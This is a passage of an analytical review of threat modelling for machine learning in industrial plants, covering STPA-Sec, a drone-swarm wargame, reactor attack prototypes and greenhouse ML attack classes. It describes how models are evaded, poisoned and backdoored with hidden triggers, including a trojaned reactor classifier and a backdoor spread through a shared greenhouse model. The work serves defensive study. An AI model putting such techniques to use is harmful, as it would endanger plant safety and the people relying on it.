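Khan and Madnick (2020), in *Cybersafety Analysis of Industrial Control Systems*, applied a refined version of STPA-Sec to a plant that makes chilled water for the buildings of an energy facility. They had found no detailed published use of the method on an industrial control system. They identified two losses, damage to critical equipment and failure to supply chilled water, and three main hazards: running outside normal limits, in the wrong sequence or with the wrong timing.

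They then found ten unsafe versions of one control action, the controller's command to increase the compressor's speed. In one, the controller fails to increase the speed when the motor is running at a critical speed, where mechanical resonance can wreck the bearings and shaft. The motor's drive normally skips such speeds, but this type of drive let users change the stored critical speeds over the network, so an attacker could keep the motor at a speed it was supposed to skip.

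Khan and Madnick traced the weakness to management, which had allowed this type of drive. Their remedies include a drive without that function, a printed list of critical speeds in the control room and a separate speed reading that does not pass through the plant's network. If an operator saw that this reading differed from the networked one, they would shut the compressor down. A review limited to the network might have led only to access control for the drive.

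The analysis takes a lot of work. The chiller controller has eight variables, such as water temperature, oil supply and motor speed. One has three states and the others have two, which gives 3 × 2⁷ = 384 combinations for a single control action. Khan and Madnick covered a small subset of these, and one of their ten unsafe actions seems to be the wrong way round. In it, the controller does not speed up when the water is already colder than the setpoint, but that is the correct behaviour.

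They did not analyse attacks on ML, but their control structure includes an outside service that could be a target. It combines plant data with weather and energy prices and uses predictive analytics to recommend efficient operating points. Suppose the service also advised operators how many water pumps to run. If too little water flows while the chiller is lightly loaded, the compressor can surge, meaning that refrigerant flows backwards and shakes the rotor until parts are damaged. Advice to switch off a pump at low load would then be an unsafe control action.

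The analyst would next ask why the model might give that advice. Someone could have falsified the current flow reading, or altered the historical data so that low flow looked safe and cheap. A compromised supplier could have delivered a different model. A constraint that the chiller controller must check the flow with its own sensor before speeding up the compressor would cover all three causes. The main attraction of STPA-Sec for ML is that the owner can block a dangerous action without predicting every attack that might lead to it. The constraint fails if the attacker also falsifies that sensor's reading.

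### A wargame with AI controllers

*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, describes an exercise that applies STPA-SEC to a drone swarm guarding a base. A computer vision model detects people, an AI agent plans the drones' missions, and one human operator supervises them. The setting is very different from a factory, but the system has the same structure of sensors, models, controllers and an operator.

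A blue team used STPA-Sec to defend the system by identifying losses, hazards and unsafe control actions, predicting attacks and choosing countermeasures. A red team followed the same steps to attack it, with incomplete knowledge of the design. The red team first worked out what any such system must do, such as planning a route and avoiding obstacles, and then looked for ways to make it do those things wrongly. Every responsibility the red team inferred was in the real design, so keeping a design secret may protect a system less than its owners hope.

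The teams listed the same four losses in different orders. The defenders put death and injury first, while the attackers put the loss of sensitive information first. The defenders also missed one hazard, a drone becoming uncontrollable.

The red team proposed 21 attacks. Twenty of them were relevant to the system, the blue team had not anticipated 11, and 10 were at least partly successful. Three attacks on the alarm function show the range:

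- Intruders dress as friendly forces. The attack fails because the defenders use machine-readable tags to identify their own people.
- Intruders wear a printed pattern that stops the vision model from recognising them. The defenders had considered two countermeasures, but nobody could say whether these would work without a practical test.
- Intruders create something ambiguous elsewhere, and the drone leaves its route to investigate. The attack succeeds, and the defenders had no countermeasure.

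The third attack succeeds although the drone behaves as designed, and it doesn't require the vision model to make a mistake. Something similar could happen in the dairy if an intruder triggered alarms at one pump to keep the only technician on shift away from another. An analyst who looked only for attacks on the model would probably miss this attack. Most of the listed attacks are of this broader kind, including radio jamming, thin wires and drained batteries. About five target the AI directly. None involves poisoned training data or inversion, although Walsh and colleagues name poisoning as a new danger at the start.

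Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec lets defenders anticipate attacks and keeps attackers from concentrating only on the AI component. The list of attacks supports the second conclusion well. The evidence for the first is weaker. The defenders anticipated 10 of 21 attacks, but no other team defended the same system with a different method, so it is unclear whether 10 is a good result. At least some of the outcomes were also judged without trying the attack, as the unresolved case of the printed pattern shows.

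### Three attacks under each method

The proposals can be compared roughly on the dairy's three difficult cases: the warmed sensor, the insider's accurate but misleading records and the contractor's permitted queries. The judgements in the table are based on the definitions and examples in each proposal.

| Method | Warmed sensor | Misleading export | Inversion by a contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
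| STRIDE-AI | Probably missed, as a signed reading looks sound | Only partly covered, since integrity concerns unauthorised changes | Covered by the definition of confidentiality, but missing from the worked example |
| ATLAS with ATT&CK for ICS | Listed as Physical Environment Access | Listed under Training Data Poisoning, which includes manipulated data collection | Listed as Invert AI Model |
| Extended IEC 62443 | Found if the testers try it | Found if the testers try it | Not covered by the four kinds of evidence |
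| STPA-Sec | Found as false feedback to a controller | Found if the analyst asks how the model learned the wrong behaviour | Found only if the owner lists the loss of information |

ATLAS has the best coverage here, with an entry for each attack, but an analyst cannot judge from an entry whether the attack matters in this plant. An analyst using ATLAS would list much the same techniques for a detector that is only advisory and a model that sets steam temperatures. STPA-Sec separates the two early, because the model that sets temperatures can cause an unsafe control action by itself. STPA-Sec is less useful for protecting secrets, since a recipe can be stolen without any unsafe action.

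### Expertise and testing

The methods also require different expertise. Mauri and Damiani wrote STRIDE-AI for security practitioners who have to deal with ML, but these practitioners still need developers to explain how data reach the model, and someone who knows where the labels come from. ATLAS suits analysts who already use ATT&CK, but they also need enough ML knowledge to decide which techniques are realistic and enough plant knowledge to trace an attack through to physical damage. OT staff will recognise most of the extended IEC 62443, except for adversarial testing, which few plants could do without a specialist. STPA-Sec depends most on process engineers and operators. They can complete the first three steps with little knowledge of ML, but in the fourth they need someone who can explain how a model might be misled.

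Nobody appears to have tested the four proposals against each other. Mauri and Damiani applied STRIDE-AI to one system, and the other proposals are based on a catalogue, an article, one chiller plant and one wargame. The case study by Koutidis and colleagues used several methods, but on different parts of a product, so it cannot show which finds more. A fair test would give several teams the same plant description and one method each, then compare how many realistic attacks they found, how many irrelevant ones they listed and how long they took. Each method would need more than one team, because a team with an ML specialist could do well with any method.

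Without such a test, an owner can reasonably choose a method based on how much authority the model has. For a model that changes setpoints or drives an actuator, the extra work of STPA-Sec is easier to justify, and the resulting constraints also guard against ordinary faults. For a detector that only advises, checking the Predictive AI entries in ATLAS against a diagram that includes the training data would take much less time. In both cases, the owner still needs IEC 62443, or something like it, to make a supplier responsible for the export and the updates.

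## Extended threat models of reactors and greenhouses

Two published threat models cover whole facilities in which ML helps make control decisions. In one, Idaho National Laboratory and several US universities analysed nuclear reactors that would run with few or no staff on site. In the other, the founder of a greenhouse technology company analysed the platform his company sells. Both added attacks on ML to a more conventional analysis of the system.

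### Listing targets in a reactor that runs itself

Designers of small and advanced reactors want plants that can operate themselves, partly to save on staff. Such a plant needs software that detects faults, predicts how they will develop, chooses a response and carries it out. *Cyber Attack and Defense Use Cases for Autonomous and Remote Operations* (Spirito, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) assesses the threats to this software in four example systems, none of them a real plant.

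Analysts using their method first list the system's processes, components and functions, and mark everything an attacker might target. They then take each target through three phases:

1. **Subversion options.** How could someone make the target do the wrong thing?
2. **Attacker capabilities.** What skills, knowledge, money and access would that take?
3. **Controls and countermeasures.** What would prevent, detect or limit the attack?

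They repeat the cycle until they understand the system well enough to set priorities.

One example is a digital twin, a computer model of a plant that takes in live data, with classifiers built by a fictional supplier. The targets include the sensor database, the training data, the supplier, its experts, the programming libraries they use and their quarterly updates. An attacker's options in the supplier's development environment include altering the training data, compromising a library and deceiving the engineers who prepare the data. The team estimates that an attacker would need at least two months of resources. Its countermeasures include restricting access to the training data and keeping an audit trail so that nobody can deny making a code change.

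This list covers much that VDMA's asset inventory left out. But the method gives no guidance on finding attacks on ML, so the team searched vulnerability databases and research papers for them, including one on the Anthi experiment with power-system classifiers.

A model can also gain authority without any connection to the controls. In one example, a small reactor powers a military base, and a separate sensor network monitors the building for anomalies. The network cannot move a valve, but if it reports more than five anomalies in an hour, the rules require operators to put the reactor into a low-power safe mode and call in an outside security team. An attacker who triggers enough false alarms could therefore cut the base's power supply at a chosen moment. An analyst who looked only at data connections would class this system as advisory and probably underestimate its risk.

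### Four attack points

For a complete decision loop, from detecting a fault to commanding the equipment, Spirito and colleagues identify four points of attack: the hardware and its communication channels, the software environment, the ML models and the interfaces. They estimate the skill required for the first three. For the hardware channels they distinguish false sensor data from false commands:

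| Attack point | Example | Estimated skill | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware channels: sensor data | Falsify the water level in a steam generator | High | The attacker must alter several readings consistently, because the detector may treat one odd reading as a failed sensor |
| Hardware channels: commands | Change a command on its way to a valve | Medium | Simulators show how the plant would respond |
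| Software environment | Disable the platform, or add or remove fault records in its database | Medium | Information about flaws in common software is public |
| ML models | Craft misleading inputs, or corrupt the training data or a supplier's update | Medium | Methods are public, but the attacker needs detailed access to the model or its supplier |
| Interfaces | Flood the plant's data network | None given | The attacker must know the particular interface |

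Two of these estimates are hard to reconcile. The team rates evasion of the model as medium-skill, but in practice an attacker would have to both craft a misleading input and deliver it, normally through the sensor channels, and the team rates that delivery as high-skill.

The high rating for sensor data also depends on the attacker's goal. Erba and Tippenhauer evaded three of four detectors without any knowledge of the process. The reactor team considers a harder attack, in which false readings lead the decision system to issue a particular harmful command. An owner could reasonably rate evading a detector as much easier than causing a chosen command.

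### Attacks by stage and goal

The team then assessed the ML infrastructure of a reactor vendor. It borrowed a table from an online article that sorts attacks by the stage of the model's life and the attacker's goal:

| Stage | Espionage | Sabotage | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Inference by poisoning | Poisoning, trojaning, backdooring | Poisoning |
| Operation | Inference attacks | Adversarial reprogramming, false negative evasion | False positive evasion |

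A false negative evasion hides something the model should flag, while a false positive evasion makes the model accept something it should reject. Trojaning and backdooring both plant a hidden trigger. Adversarial reprogramming usually means making a model perform a task its owner did not intend.

The team wrote one scenario for each of six attack types:

| Attack | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | An attacker alters field data on its way to a classifier that combines readings from across the plant |
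| Trojaning | A classifier learns to label a rare, critical event as harmless when a trigger appears |
| Backdooring | A hidden weakness in the model that selects strategies survives later retraining |
| False positive evasion | A face recognition system admits an intruder who carries a stolen identity card |
| Inference | An insider works out how the event classifier makes its decisions |
| Adversarial reprogramming | A camera that watches nuclear material fails to report a thief |

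Two of the six involve doors and cameras instead of the reactor. Including them is sensible because an intruder who gets past a door may reach a sensor or a controller. A threat model that began with the reactor process could easily omit them.

The trojaning scenario is based on a strained analogy. Its source, a research paper on neural networks, compared choosing a trigger to scanning someone's brain for things that would excite them. The reactor team turned this into a plan in which the attacker finds out which rare events excite nuclear engineers. Engineers' feelings do not affect which pattern activates a neuron, and the team's later prototype used the network's own weights instead.

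### A poisoning scenario that is really evasion

In the poisoning scenario, the classifier runs on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can configure for fast calculation. The attacker can change the readings before they arrive, take over the program that receives them, or tamper with the chip. The first two attacks leave the trained model unchanged, so they would count as evasion under NIST's taxonomy. Tampering with the chip would be closer to model poisoning.

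An attack's name matters because owners choose controls based on it. Vetting the dairy's historian export helps against poisoning but would not stop somebody who changes live readings. Defending against that requires authenticated messages, a second sensor and checks that the readings agree. An owner who thinks poisoning happens on the live network could leave the training store unprotected.

The same confusion affects the countermeasures. The team recommends adversarial training against poisoning on the grounds that the attacker injects data during training, but in its scenario nobody alters the training data. Adversarial training is still a reasonable control for the scenario because it prepares a model for altered live inputs, but it would give an owner little protection against corrupted training records.

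Other matches are even looser. The team took five kinds of defence from a survey of attacks on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. They admit they do not know which attacks two of the five would stop, and they name no specific defence for adversarial reprogramming. That scenario is also actually an evasion attack, because the attacker alters the video so that the classifier raises no alarm.

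### What the 2022 prototypes achieved

In 2022 the project moved from scenarios to working attacks, apart from the copying of classifiers already described. Undergraduates did most of the technical work, and most of the researchers had never attacked ML before. Spirito and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that many of the stories built around the attacks are unlikely to succeed as written. The data came from two simulators of pressurised-water reactors.

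**Evasion.** The target was a neural network that identified types of transient from 27 measurements with 87% accuracy. The attack calculates whether raising or lowering each measurement makes a chosen wrong answer more likely, then moves every measurement by the same small amount, each in its own direction. Early attempts needed changes of 5% of a measurement's range to have any effect, but later ones made the network classify some transients as normal operation with changes of 1% or less. The attack could not make the network mistake every type of transient for every other.

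The altered readings also fooled models that were not used to design them. One example that the network mistook for another type of transient also fooled a decision tree. Of 12 altered examples, 7 fooled a nearest-neighbour model, but only 2 of those produced the answer the attacker wanted. An attacker could use this transfer to hide a transient, but would have little control over what operators saw instead.

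A change of 1% is small enough to pass for instrument error in many plants. But the attacker could alter all 27 measurements, and the method did not check whether the altered readings were physically possible. The researchers tried at most a few dozen examples, so the work gives no success rate.

The trojan attack targeted a neural network that classified 97 simulated measurements as steady operation or transient. The attacker retrained it on 200 samples, half of which contained a trigger. The first trigger was a flattened picture of the Apple logo, which affected 12 measurements.

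The attack initially succeeded about 75% of the time when the trigger was meant to signal a transient, and about half the time when it was meant to signal steady operation. The researchers traced the failures to their own program, which sometimes attached the trigger to the neuron most important for the opposite answer. After they fixed this, all 12 trials of one version and all 6 of the other succeeded. The network still classified ordinary samples accurately, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary data would not notice the attack.

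Randomly chosen sets of 12 measurements worked as well as the original set, and five or six measurements were enough for consistent results. The attacker must therefore influence the training and, later, at least five or six live readings. The researchers left tests on outside data for later work, so the perfect score shows that the network learned the trigger, but not how well the trigger would work on readings from another period or plant.

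They also suggest detecting a trojan by examining the model's mistakes, since a trojaned model tends to put most of them under one label. That test is weak for a binary classifier, which often errs mostly in one direction even without a trojan. An untouched model of a steam generator from the same project mistook transients for steady operation 4.4% of the time and steady operation for transients only 0.4% of the time.

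In **label flipping**, the attacker changes the labels on a limited number of training records, choosing those that will do the most damage. The results against a linear classifier were erratic. It was only 72% accurate before the attack, and the researchers suspected a programming error or a poor match between model and data. On a small artificial dataset, the attack behaved as expected, with training accuracy staying level while test accuracy fell steeply. A nearest-neighbour model of the reactor data also got steadily worse as the attacker flipped more labels.

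The most striking figure in this part of the work comes from a different attack, which alters the test inputs and is therefore evasion. The researchers concluded that changing about 0.12% of the test data cut accuracy from around 94% to 50%. This cannot be right for the whole test set. They altered at most 68 of its 503 rows, so even if every altered row went from right to wrong, accuracy would fall only to about

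94% − 68/503 ≈ 80%.

The 50% probably describes only the altered rows, which the researchers also tested separately. The "0.12%" looks like it was meant as the fraction 0.12, or 12% of the rows.

### The untested part of the decision loop

The prototypes attacked individual classifiers. The project had also designed a full autonomous control system, in which one model detects abnormal conditions, others diagnose them, and a final model recommends raising the temperature, lowering it, continuing or shutting down. The 2022 report left attacks on this chain of models to future work, so it was unknown whether fooling a classifier would lead to a harmful command or whether a later model would detect the error.

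The team did test attacks on conventional control, using a real PLC connected to a reactor simulator. When they cut the command to a feedwater valve to 80% of its proper value, the pump controller usually compensated. When they held the valve at a fixed position during a change of power, the reactor shut itself down. A single wrong command can therefore have no effect or trigger a safeguard, depending on the rest of the plant, and the same could easily be true of a wrong classification.

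*Cyber threat assessment of machine learning driven autonomous control systems* (2023), a journal article from Georgia Tech and Idaho National Laboratory, continues the work with a testbed that imitates a reactor's digital instrumentation.

A gap analysis is the most practical of the 2022 recommendations for plant owners. For each type of attack, security staff write down what the attack would need to succeed, choose controls that would make success very unlikely, and compare these with the controls they already have. Regulators could require owners to protect training data as security information and to keep a model's outputs for the life of the plant, so that investigators can later check whether the model behaved normally.

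### A greenhouse platform with 123 threats

Greenhouses and indoor farms have far less to protect than reactors, but some already use several kinds of ML together. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (Andrii Vakhnovskyi, April 2026) covers a platform that runs in more than 30 commercial facilities across the United States. Its bottom layer consists of sensors and equipment. Above that, an industrial computer at each site controls the climate, and a cloud service at the top manages all the sites and shares what their models have learned.

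On the site computer, a small neural network tunes the controllers and an autoencoder detects anomalies. A reinforcement learning system manages energy use. Customers can set the platform to one of four levels of autonomy, from monitoring only to full optimisation.

Vakhnovskyi combined four methods that each do a separate job:

- **STRIDE** generates the threats. The data flow diagram has 25 elements: 10 types of sensor, 5 types of actuator, the site computer, 4 communication channels, 3 cloud components and 2 outside services. He applied all six STRIDE categories to every element.
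- **ATT&CK for ICS** links the threats to techniques, 19 in all.
- **IEC 62443** organises the defences. The diagram has seven trust boundaries: the building's perimeter, the control network, the site computer, the internet connection, the cloud platform, outside services and the users. He grouped these into five zones, with higher security levels towards the cloud.
- **DREAD** sets priorities. Vakhnovskyi adds up the five ratings instead of averaging them, so totals run from 5 to 50.

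The result is 123 threats, of which tampering accounts for 28, the most of any category.

### Five attacks on the greenhouse's models

STRIDE did not produce the paper's main contribution on ML. Vakhnovskyi built five attack classes by combining known attacks from ML research with the physics, biology and economics of greenhouses:

| Attack class | What the attacker does | Intended result | Proposed defence |
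|---|---|---|---|
| Destabilising the controller tuner | Feeds it slightly biased readings for days or weeks | Controllers that swing wildly after a disturbance | Limits on how fast the tuning can change |
| Shifting the anomaly detector's baseline | Adds small, slowly growing anomalies while it retrains | A detector that accepts dangerous conditions | A second detector, fixed when the site opened |
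| Spreading a backdoor between sites | Corrupts one site's contribution to a shared model | Other sites' models misbehave when a trigger appears | Combining updates in a way that resists outliers |
| Harmful growing schedules | Writes schedules that stay within every limit but suit the crop badly | Damaged plants and no alarm | Checks on how the plants respond over time |
| Corrupting the energy optimiser's reward | Makes it favour slightly poor conditions that save energy | Better energy figures, worse crops | Regular checks of crop quality |

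The attack on the tuner is the least familiar. A PID controller, the standard type in industry, sets its output from the current error e, the accumulated error and the rate of change:

u = K_p e + K_i ∫ e dt + K_d de/dt.

The neural network chooses the three gains, K_p, K_i and K_d. Bad gains can stay hidden, as in a simplified loop where the controller corrects a fraction g of the temperature error at each step. An initial error e₀ becomes (1 − g)ᵏe₀ after k steps. If opening a door causes an error of 5 °C, a controller with g = 0.5 reduces it to 0.16 °C in five steps. With g = 1.9, the controller overshoots every time, and after five steps the room is still 2.95 °C off in the opposite direction. Until the door opens, e₀ is zero and the two controllers behave identically.

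Vakhnovskyi describes this tuner as having mathematical guarantees of stability but does not explain how the attack would succeed despite them. Such guarantees generally depend on assumptions about the measurements, so biased readings might invalidate them, but this needs a demonstration, at least in simulation.

Shifting the detector's baseline closely resembles the attacks that Kravchik and colleagues carried out on water plant detectors. A greenhouse makes the shift harder to notice, because normal readings already drift as plants grow and seasons change. This drift also weakens the proposed defence, because a detector left unchanged since opening day would become outdated, as one did on SWaT.

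The shared model is more exposed than its counterparts in consumer technology because so few sites contribute to it. Federations of this kind have between 5 and 30 members, so if all sites count equally, one compromised site has between a thirtieth and a fifth of the weight in the average. If five sites propose changes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 5.0 to one parameter, the mean is 1.16, mostly because of the last site. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values, is 0.23. But trimming can also discard changes from an honest site that differs for good reason, and this platform covers eight climate zones.

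Vakhnovskyi's example of a backdoor trigger, a carbon dioxide reading of 842 parts per million together with a nutrient conductivity of 2.31, may often occur naturally, although he considers this unlikely. If the two readings varied evenly and independently over 100 and 50 possible values, the pair would occur on average once in 5,000 readings. The platform stores readings every 10 seconds, or 8,640 a day, so the trigger would appear by accident between one and two times a day on average. A stealthy trigger would need to combine more measurements, which fits the reactor students' result.

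The growing schedules do not clearly belong with the other four. Vakhnovskyi treats the plant as the "classifier" that the attacker fools, but the attack can work without any model giving a wrong answer. STPA-Sec would handle the case more naturally, as a set of individually acceptable commands that together cause a loss.

His best general defence is to check the sensors against the crop itself. If they report ideal conditions while a camera shows poor growth, somebody should inspect them. He believes no other industrial field has this option, though laboratory tests of finished products serve a similar purpose in many factories, including dairies. Such checks are slow, so they would help against the corrupted reward but not against a dangerous release of gas.

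### How many threats concern ML, and how they scored

The main text identifies five threats that plainly concern ML (T066 and T090 to T093), about 4% of the 123. The supplementary catalogue may contain others. T066 is an unprotected connection through which an intruder could switch the platform from monitoring to full autonomy. Vakhnovskyi describes T090 to T093 as ways for one customer to poison models shared with other customers. In T093, an attacker uploads a replacement model to the cloud without logging in, and the cloud distributes it to every site.

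Only two of the five threats have scores in the text, 44 for T066 and 48 for T093, both in the critical range of 40 to 50. An ordinary security review would also be most likely to find these two, because each fault is a missing access check. Vakhnovskyi argues that IEC 62443 does not address T090 to T093, but the standard's authentication requirements would cover T093.

The five attack classes have no scores, so an owner can't tell from the ranking whether to spend money on defending against a slow attack on the tuner before, for example, a false temperature command to the air conditioning (46).

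The ranking also separates the threats poorly. Of the 123, 47 are critical, 48 high, 27 medium and 1 low, so more than three quarters fall in the top two groups. Adding up the five scales also hides large differences in consequence. T093, in which a corrupted model might ruin crops at 30 sites, ties with T055, in which an attacker holds open the carbon dioxide supply and silences the alarm. In the paper's example, gas enters a sealed room of 10,000 cubic feet at 50 cubic feet an hour, which adds about 5,000 parts per million an hour. The room would reach 40,000 parts per million, a level immediately dangerous to life, in about eight hours. An owner would reasonably deal with the gas before the corrupted model.

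The mapping to ATT&CK for ICS is also rough. Vakhnovskyi classifies the uploaded model under Modify Program, which leads an analyst to protect the repository but not to test the model's behaviour. He leaves out the Collection tactic, although one of his examples, a leak of growing recipes between customers, uses a technique from that tactic.

### What an insider's case study can establish

Vakhnovskyi, the paper's only author, founded and runs the company whose platform he analysed. He therefore has knowledge of a working system that outsiders rarely get, whereas the reactor team had no operating plant to study. He also has a commercial interest. His survey of ten greenhouse technology vendors, which did not include his own company, found one published vulnerability, no rewards for reporting flaws and no IEC 62443 certificates. The low number of published vulnerabilities may mean only that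 few people have looked for them.

Some of the threats may not exist in the product. Vakhnovskyi describes the missing access checks behind T066 and T093 as facts, but he also states that the paper reveals no unknown vulnerabilities. If the checks are missing, customers need a repair; otherwise, the high scores describe a hypothetical platform. He planned a review by outside experts that might have settled such questions, but did not finish it in time.

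He compares his 123 threats favourably with 58 in an earlier model of field agriculture and 126 in one of smart greenhouses. Such totals are a poor measure of quality. Applying six categories to 25 elements gives 150 combinations to consider, so a more finely divided diagram will usually yield more threats. His diagram has ten elements for the sensors but only one for the site computer, including its tuner and anomaly detector. Dividing that computer into its models, training data and update path might have brought more of the ML threats into the catalogue.

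Neither project ran a conventional analysis of the same system first, so their results can't show how many attacks the extension added. The reactor team took its attack types from an online article, and Vakhnovskyi took his from ML research, so the knowledge of attacks came from outside the method, as it had for the SecMLOps team.

Building a prototype can also correct a threat model. The reactor team wrote its scenarios first and then learned from prototypes which parts made sense. Bhat and Kumar (2025) instead started with a prototype that combines farm sensors with AI, then used STRIDE and attack trees to find weaknesses in its sensors, data and model. They also suggest that attackers could manipulate an agricultural AI assistant through its prompts to cause biological harm, but they base this on research trends, not on their prototype.

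## Incidents, practitioner surveys and official guidance

The attacks in the reactor and greenhouse studies came from analysts and prototypes. No well-known incident shows an attacker evading, poisoning or inverting an ML model in a working plant. The real attacks on models that Vassilev and colleagues cite hit online services, and the best-known industrial incidents were much simpler. MITRE publishes case studies with ATLAS. The catalogue is growing quickly, so analysts should search the case studies again for each new threat model.

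### What attackers have done to plants

Ginter, Hale and Walhof (2026), in *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report*, counted 57 cyber attacks in 2025 that had physical consequences in industry, transport or infrastructure, down from 76 in 2024. The count includes attacks that disabled only office computers if they disrupted physical operations. Most were ransomware attacks by criminals who want money and rarely care how a physical process behaves. Hacktivists and states, who do try to cause physical effects, carried out 14 attacks, twice as many as in 2024.

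Some of these attacks were crude. Someone misoperated a Norwegian dam for hours, and a small Polish hydroelectric plant suffered a short outage, both apparently through control equipment exposed to the internet. In Russia, attackers flooded the animal-product tracking systems with traffic, and meat plants that could not switch to paper certificates stopped processing for days.

The closest parallel to evasion is the grounding of the container ship MSC Antonia in the Red Sea, which was caused by GPS jamming. Jamming corrupts the signals a navigation system receives and requires no access to the ship's computers, much like warming the pipe beside the dairy's sensor. Ginter and colleagues conclude that operators need several independent checks on important external inputs, and the same advice applies to a model's sensors.

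They also suggest why sophisticated attacks are rare. State attackers will use the cheapest tools that achieve the objective, because defenders soon learn to recognise an expensive tool once it has been used. An attacker who can open a dam through an exposed control panel has no reason to deceive a model. By the same argument, states could carry out more sophisticated attacks than they have so far if the cheap methods stopped working. Waterfall, one of the report's two publishers, sells the one-way network gateways that the report recommends, so it has an interest in a high estimate of the threat.

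### Why an empty record is weak evidence

Ginter and colleagues count only publicly disclosed, deliberate attacks that had physical consequences and that they can confirm with high confidence. They exclude equipment failures and pure data theft. These rules are sensible but would leave out most successful attacks on ML. If an intruder wore out the dairy's pump while hiding the damage from the anomaly detector, the staff would probably record an equipment failure. If a contractor inverted the product-identification model, that would count as data theft.

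An attack that evades a detector raises no alarm, so nobody has an obvious reason to investigate. A log of the model's inputs would help only a little, because it would contain the same false readings that the model received. To spot them, staff would have to compare the log with a second sensor or a damaged pump. Many plants probably do not keep such logs, since official advice to do so is recent.

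A rough calculation shows how little the silence proves. Suppose that owners recognise one attack on ML in ten, and that one recognised attack in five becomes public. Each attack then has a 2% chance of entering the public record. If ten attacks had happened, the chance of hearing about none would be

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%.

Even if there had been 150 attacks, there would be a 5% chance that none became public. The two rates are guesses, but the result stays similar as long as both are low. Simpler attacks still work, which is a better reason than the lack of public cases to think that attacks on machine learning are rare.

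### Would the US reporting rule capture such an attack?

Mandatory reporting could fill some of this gap. Under the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), infrastructure companies will have to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. These duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed its September 2026 target and sent the rule for White House review on 1 October, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The rule will probably take effect in early 2027, according to the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

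The proposed version of CISA's rule (Federal Register, 2024) is therefore the best guide to what companies will have to report. In *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) think the requirements are unlikely to change much. CISA heard many requests for a narrower rule at its June meetings but did not commit to one.

Under the proposal, a company must report an incident that leads to any of four impacts:

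- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in its information systems, which include OT
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operational systems and processes
- a disruption of its business or industrial operations
- unauthorised access through a compromised supplier, cloud service or similar provider

The attacker's technique makes no difference for the first three impacts, so the rule can cover evasion and poisoning without naming them. A company must report if it reasonably believes that somebody acted without lawful authority, even if it hasn't confirmed the cause.

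Two conditions narrow this considerably. The impact must actually have happened, so a company need not report an attempt that its defences stopped. Somebody also has to suspect an attack. Applied to the dairy, assuming that it is large enough for the rule to cover, the proposal would give roughly these results:

| Event | Reportable? |
|---|---|
| An intruder hides damage to the main pump from the detector, and the pump's failure stops production | Yes, but only if the staff suspect more than wear |
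| Someone warms the temperature sensor and the dairy loses several batches | Unclear, since nobody altered information inside a system |
| Engineers find poisoned records in the historian export before retraining | Probably, if an intruder had lasting access to the network; probably not, if an authorised insider produced them |
| A compromised supplier delivers a corrupted model | Yes, if the attacker gained access to the dairy's systems or data; otherwise it depends on the harm done |
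| A contractor inverts the product-identification model through a valid account | Probably not |

It is unclear whether warming a temperature sensor counts as a cyber incident, because CISA defines one as something that, without lawful authority, actually jeopardises an information system or the information on it. A lawyer could argue that a false temperature jeopardises the integrity of the historian's data, and another could answer that the historian accurately recorded what the sensor measured.

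Companies need not report tests they commission, such as hiring specialists to try to evade a detector. Fein and colleagues note that the reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, so even a reported attack might not become public. However, CISA plans to use the reports to identify trends and warn other companies.

### Who would recognise an attack

Reporting depends on somebody suspecting an attack, so it matters whether the people who build and defend models can recognise one. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, studied two small groups. Twelve professionals with experience in security, privacy or ML answered a ten-minute online questionnaire about their training, concerns and the weaknesses they had encountered. Fifteen students at Carnegie Mellon University attempted two short security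 challenges and answered questions before and after. The harder challenge was to feed false training data to a bakery's chatbot until it mistook a particular cookie for another product.

Five of the 12 professionals had encountered security vulnerabilities in ML projects. Of the eight who had worked with neural networks, five chose poisoning as the most plausible attack against one, two chose altered inputs and one chose extracting information from the model. Industrial research puts more emphasis on evasion (altered inputs), which was the largest group of attacks on AI in Kim and colleagues' survey.

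The professionals considered information disclosure and tampering the most serious STRIDE threats to ML, and worried least about denial of service and elevation of privilege. They also cared more about the confidentiality and integrity of a model's data than about its availability. Plants usually put availability first, so an ML security specialist and a plant engineer may start a threat model with opposite priorities.

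Kakkad and colleagues report that participants with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on ML, but those with a background in ML were not. The sample was small, so this is only a hint. They ran six tests, each giving a p-value, the probability of a link at least that strong arising by chance. The p-values were 0.017 for security education and 0.035 for security work experience. Correcting for six tests lowers the usual threshold of 0.05 to about 0.008, and only privacy work experience, at 0.001, passes. In their text, however, they claim that privacy education mattered and privacy work experience did not.

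Nearly all the students had taken part in security challenges before. Nine had learned about web attacks from them and nine about cryptography, but only one about attacks on ML. None of the professionals named such challenges as a way to follow these threats. They relied on courses, blogs and social media. After the experiment, more students rejected the statement that ML and security are unrelated.

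The study's title describes a comparison between industry and academia, but the two groups answered different questions, so the study cannot show that they disagree about any threat. The students were volunteers already interested in security, and none of the questions concerned industrial plants. Larger studies that Kakkad and colleagues cite give some support to the general worry. In interviews at 28 organisations, most ML engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure ML systems. In a study of smaller companies, practitioners often confused attacks on ML with ordinary security problems. An incident responder who does this might record a stolen password without checking what happened to the model.

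### Do older estimates of attackers' skill still hold?

VDMA's likelihood points and the reactor team's skill ratings both assume that attackers get little help from AI. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (November 2026) claims that attackers now use AI to find vulnerabilities, compromise devices and target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can keep up. It draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 people from industry, government and the security community, so it is useful as a record of what defenders fear but does not measure attackers' skill.

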